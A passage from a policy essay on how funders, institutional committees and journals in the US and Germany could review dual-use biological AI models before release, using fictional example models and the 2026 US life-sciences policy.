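2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution analyse the risks and benefits before applying. The committee has at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal, they write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that no prohibited research takes place.
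4. A single government-wide body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.
5. The committee checks the plan at least once a year. A researcher whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The government-wide body can audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be ineligible for up to five years.

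#### What the new policy does about models

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The policy does apply if a laboratory proposes to make what the software designed and the result would meet the policy's definitions. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will also convene a group to monitor advances in AI and biology.

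Hasp's developers could therefore train the model and post its weights without sending anything to the government's review body. They would need a review if they wanted to put one of Hasp's proteins into a dangerous virus and test whether the virus then attached better to human cells. The review applies at the laboratory step, which is still the hardest part of misuse, but it doesn't cover outsiders who download Hasp and have no federal grant.

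The policy's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers AI models. Research that is "not prohibited" can still require assessment, and the policy counts bioinformatics as a life science, a field in which funded institutions must check all their research. But its definitions cover research "with a biological agent", so a group that only trains a model could usually answer that its work falls outside them. The new policy also omits the 2024 advice that institutions oversee dual-use models.

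NIH's proposed new rules for laboratory safety would not fill the gap either, because they do not cover model weights. The draft from NIH (2026) would extend the work of institutional biosafety committees to known or potential biohazards in laboratories, including unmodified pathogens.

#### Where the policy stood in late 2026

Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, although another passage in the policy seems to give them until January 2027. Nobody seems to have publicly announced that the body or the guidance is in place. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that one passage requires a committee only at institutions whose federally funded research might be dangerous, while another requires one wherever there is any federal life-science funding.

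According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects flagged under the 2025 order will stay paused until NIH has its own requirements. In September 2026, 16 months after the order, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described them as paused.

### Committees for every field in Germany

Germany has a broader scheme. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of university research, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, asked institutions to set up ethics committees for security-relevant research. The committees can advise researchers in any field if someone could directly misuse their work to cause serious harm.

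A German group could therefore ask its committee about a protein model even if it planned no experiments on pathogens. The disadvantage is that a committee that covers every field may have to assess both drones and genomic models, and its members would probably need outside help with both.

### Funders that review proposals voluntarily

Many funders do no rigorous biosecurity review of the proposals they receive, according to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*. NTI launched the compact in 2024 to change this. After the signatories' first forum that October, NTI listed the founding members as Sentinel Bio, the Global Health Security Fund and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

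Funders that sign CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* commit to reviewing biosecurity and biosafety before funding a project and checking afterwards whether the researchers follow good practice. They also commit to writing an implementation plan, putting a person or team in charge, and sharing what they learn with other funders.

NTI has since published guidance on how to do the reviews. HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders* reports that the guidance recommends a three-step process, applied only to proposals that have already scored well scientifically. A funder that receives 1,000 proposals and shortlists 100 would assess only those 100 for risk. But the risk reviewers would start after their colleagues already want to fund the project, which may make them reluctant to object.

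NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) began with conventional pathogen research. Its sample procedure applies to proposals that involve or could generate highly transmissible and virulent agents, so a funder that followed it literally might not review a general protein model. Jaime Yassif of NTI told the National Academies workshop that the founding organisations were paying more attention to AI models. She also thought reviews before funding could catch risks early, especially outside the United States, where the federal rules have less influence.

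The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has a single risk framework meant for all biological foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. One of its own models predicts how healthy and diseased cells behave. Girish Patangay told the National Academies workshop that the initiative aims to reduce risks at every level without slowing research or blocking access.

This seems a better fit for AI than a list of pathogens, since a model of human cells may involve no pathogen. The organisation can also act at several points, by refusing a grant, leaving data out of its own models or declining to host someone else's. But when it reviews its own model, it is in much the same position as a university judging its own staff. Patangay acknowledged the organisation's inexperience, saying "We're new to this space".

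### How often a review changes a project

Developers and sponsors can change a model or its release. EvolutionaryScale left viral data out of ESM3 as a precaution, and a government sponsor told the national laboratory group to restrict its epidemic model. No one seems to have published a count of how often upstream reviews have changed or stopped work on a biological AI model.

Risky work that review prevents is even harder to count at institutions and funders than at journals. A researcher who drops a risky aim after a phone call with a funder may leave no record, and unfunded proposals usually stay private. The 2024 US policy called for an annual public report on the types of enhanced-pathogen experiment that received funding, which would have left out the proposals reviewers turned down.

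The government-wide body in the 2026 policy must report publicly each year on its recommendations. If the reports include numbers, outsiders could see how often it objects, though mostly in cases involving laboratory work. To learn more about models, funders could keep each original proposal and compare it with what they finally supported. They would need to record any dataset the developers removed and any weights the developers agreed to withhold, because these can change while a project's title and budget stay the same.

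### Problems with relying on earlier review

#### Developers with private money

Federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research, apart from rules on certain dangerous agents and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Under the 2026 policy, however, a university with federal life-science funding must report potentially dangerous work each year, even if a charity or company pays for it.

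The policy only encourages organisations without federal funds to follow similar procedures, and warns that failing to do so may affect their future eligibility. Larkspur, the fictional company that sells access to its model, has little to lose because it doesn't want a grant. Some of the best-known biological models, including ESM3 and AlphaGenome, came from companies. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, reports that a government working group will explore further rules that could cover private research, but the policy says stopping all dangerous gain-of-function work would require a new law.

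#### Institutions that judge their own staff

A university benefits when its researchers win grants and publish in Nature. Members of its review committee who have no personal stake in a project may still be reluctant to offend a powerful colleague or the dean who wants the grant.

The 2026 penalties create the opposite pressure, because a committee may restrict harmless work to be safe if one mistake could lose its university years of federal funding. An audit could check whether "no" was the right answer for a purely computational project, but if it was, the policy does not penalize the university for letting the project go ahead. A committee that reviewed such a project voluntarily would therefore mostly feel the pressure to approve it.

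#### Nobody with all the expertise

Patangay said funders can't analyse a model's risks as well as the researchers who build it. Jim Brase expected government funders to look to research institutions for guidance, because the funders may lack the motivation or expertise to write it alone. Imperiale said researchers know their own work but often don't recognise its risks. If all three are right, a funder could leave the risk assessment to a university, which could leave it to the model's developers, who may not recognise the risks.

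The government-wide body is meant to include experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The list includes cybersecurity but not machine learning, though the body can add other fields. A university committee of five biologists could meet every requirement even if none of them knew how to test a model after fine-tuning.

Local committees would also get little practice. By the earlier estimate, RAND's index would rate as Red or Amber about 30 of the models that Epoch AI counted from September 2024 onwards. If each came from a different institution, no local committee would have seen more than one, while a shared panel would have seen them all.

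#### Abilities that appear after training

Before training, a committee can read a plan but can't test the model. Hasp's purpose suggests an obvious misuse, but the developers of a broad genomic model may not know what it will be able to do. Patangay compared this to 3D printers, which turned out to be able to make guns.

A second review after training would help. Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University, speaking for one of the workshop's groups, suggested framing assessments as if-then statements. For Hasp, the committee could decide in advance to keep the weights private if the fine-tuned model clearly beats open tools, much like the limit in a registered risk assessment. A second review still wouldn't cover a dataset that appears a year after release.

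#### Mistakes that stop the research

Readers still get the article when a journal wrongly asks for a model's weights to stay private, but a funder's mistaken refusal to pay for the model may leave no article, no model, and no way to check later whether the refusal was a mistake. The long US pause shows that controls applied before publication can delay research without anyone judging a particular project.

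Premise 6 is therefore false for some decisions. A funder or committee can more easily change a project's aims and training data, which an editor sees too late to influence. But an editor may be the first outsider to question a privately funded developer, and can see test results that didn't exist when a committee approved the plan.

### Journals as checkers of prior review

Medical journals already rely on ethics committees to review research on people. A committee reviews the plan before the first volunteer joins, and the journal later asks which committee approved it. The editor doesn't usually repeat the review, but researchers know they will struggle to publish without one.

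Journals could do the same for biological AI models. They would ask for proof that a competent body had reviewed the model before its release, and let that body judge the danger. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad suggested at the National Academies workshop that researchers could submit or register a risk analysis with funders, institutions or preprint servers and get academic credit for it.

Journals can build on the 2026 US policy. If a journal tells authors to identify covered research in their cover letters, the policy requires them to also describe their precautions, any conditions the funder set on sharing information, and the status of the institutional review. The policy also lists informing publishers before submission as a possible safeguard. Most papers that present only a model would fall outside these rules, so a journal would have to add a broader question to cover them.

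An editor could check the answers without estimating how dangerous the model is:

| What the authors provide | When the editor should ask for more |
|---|---|
| The reviewing body and its members' fields | Nobody on it knew machine learning, or nobody knew biosecurity |
| The dates of the review and the release | The weights were already public |
| What the reviewers saw | They read a summary but saw no test results |
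| The conditions they set | The authors' release plan breaks one |
| A contact at the reviewing body | The contact can't confirm the review |

This rule would extend early review to developers whom funders can't reach. If Larkspur's scientists want to publish, the company would have to arrange a review before launching the model, even though no grant requires one. The rule still wouldn't affect a company that doesn't want to publish.

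#### A certificate from a weak committee

Authors who can't find a lenient journal might look for a lenient committee instead. A journal should therefore ask whether any other body has reviewed the model and what that body concluded.

A certificate from a review board can be worthless. In 2009, undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office persuaded a commercial ethics board to approve a human trial of a surgical product that did not exist. If journals relied on certificates for AI models, they would need a shared list of acceptable reviewers, and someone would have to test those reviewers occasionally, perhaps by sending them invented models with a hidden problem.

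Committees and journals might also rely too much on each other. A committee unsure about a model could approve it because the journal will look again, and the editor could then publish it because the committee approved. If an editor or peer reviewer notices a danger that the committee missed, the journal should return the question to the committee and wait for an answer. If the answer is unconvincing, ASM's committee or others like it could handle the case.

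#### Proof that most authors can't yet get

When medical editors required trial registration, a public registry already existed. In the United States, no comparable body seems to be responsible for reviewing purely computational models, so if a journal required proof of review next month, many authors would have no way to get it.

Universities could have an existing committee review models before publication. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes biosafety committees, human-research ethics boards and animal-care committees as the foundations of institutional oversight, and proposes to strengthen the biosafety committees and make them more consistent with the other two. A biosafety committee could review models if it added a machine-learning specialist and a security specialist, though most universities would do better to share these specialists with other universities.

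Journals could announce a review requirement a year or two ahead and at first accept reviews from a university, a funder or an independent panel. They should require review only for models with a worrying ability or sensitive training data. Otherwise, committees would spend most of their time on low-risk models, such as those that count cells.

### An author with no committee

Suppose a retired software engineer with no employer or grant fine-tunes a public protein model on rented computers and writes a paper about the result. Workshop participants asked how registering projects before they start could work for researchers outside institutions, and left the question open.

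If a researcher's model predicts which enzymes survive a hot wash, her answers to the journal's first few questions should be enough, and she needs no review by her institution or funder. Going by the risk index, the same would be true of about 39 in 40 papers on biological AI models.

Suppose an independent researcher submits a paper on Tansy, a model that designs virus shells to avoid the immune system so that gene therapies work better. Her paper calls for a review before publication. Exempting her would be a mistake, because a university group could then avoid review by having an outside collaborator submit its paper alone. Automatically rejecting her paper would punish her for working independently, even though Tansy may be no more dangerous than models already available.

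If no ethics committee was available, medical journals commonly accept a statement that the authors followed the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for research on people. Tansy's author could sign a similar statement, but she would then be the only judge of her own model, and she may know very little about viruses.

The journal could instead send her to an independent panel, such as the one journals might share. A review by three members, each working eight hours at $150 an hour, would cost $3,600. She may not be able to afford that, and a panel paid by authors might be tempted to please them, so publishers should pay. Even 200 such authors a year would produce only about five cases, costing $18,000 in total.

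The panel would still have less power over her than a university has over its staff. Even if she agreed to the panel's recommendation of managed access, she could post the weights the day after publication without risking a job or a grant. The journal could ask her to have a trusted host run Tansy for approved users before the article appears, but it couldn't make her delete her own copy.

The larger problem may be that the review comes too late. She might upload Tansy as soon as it works and not think of writing a paper until months later. By then, the panel could advise only on the article and on anything she hasn't yet shared. To reach her sooner, the site where she uploads the model or the company that rents her the computers would have to ask the questions.
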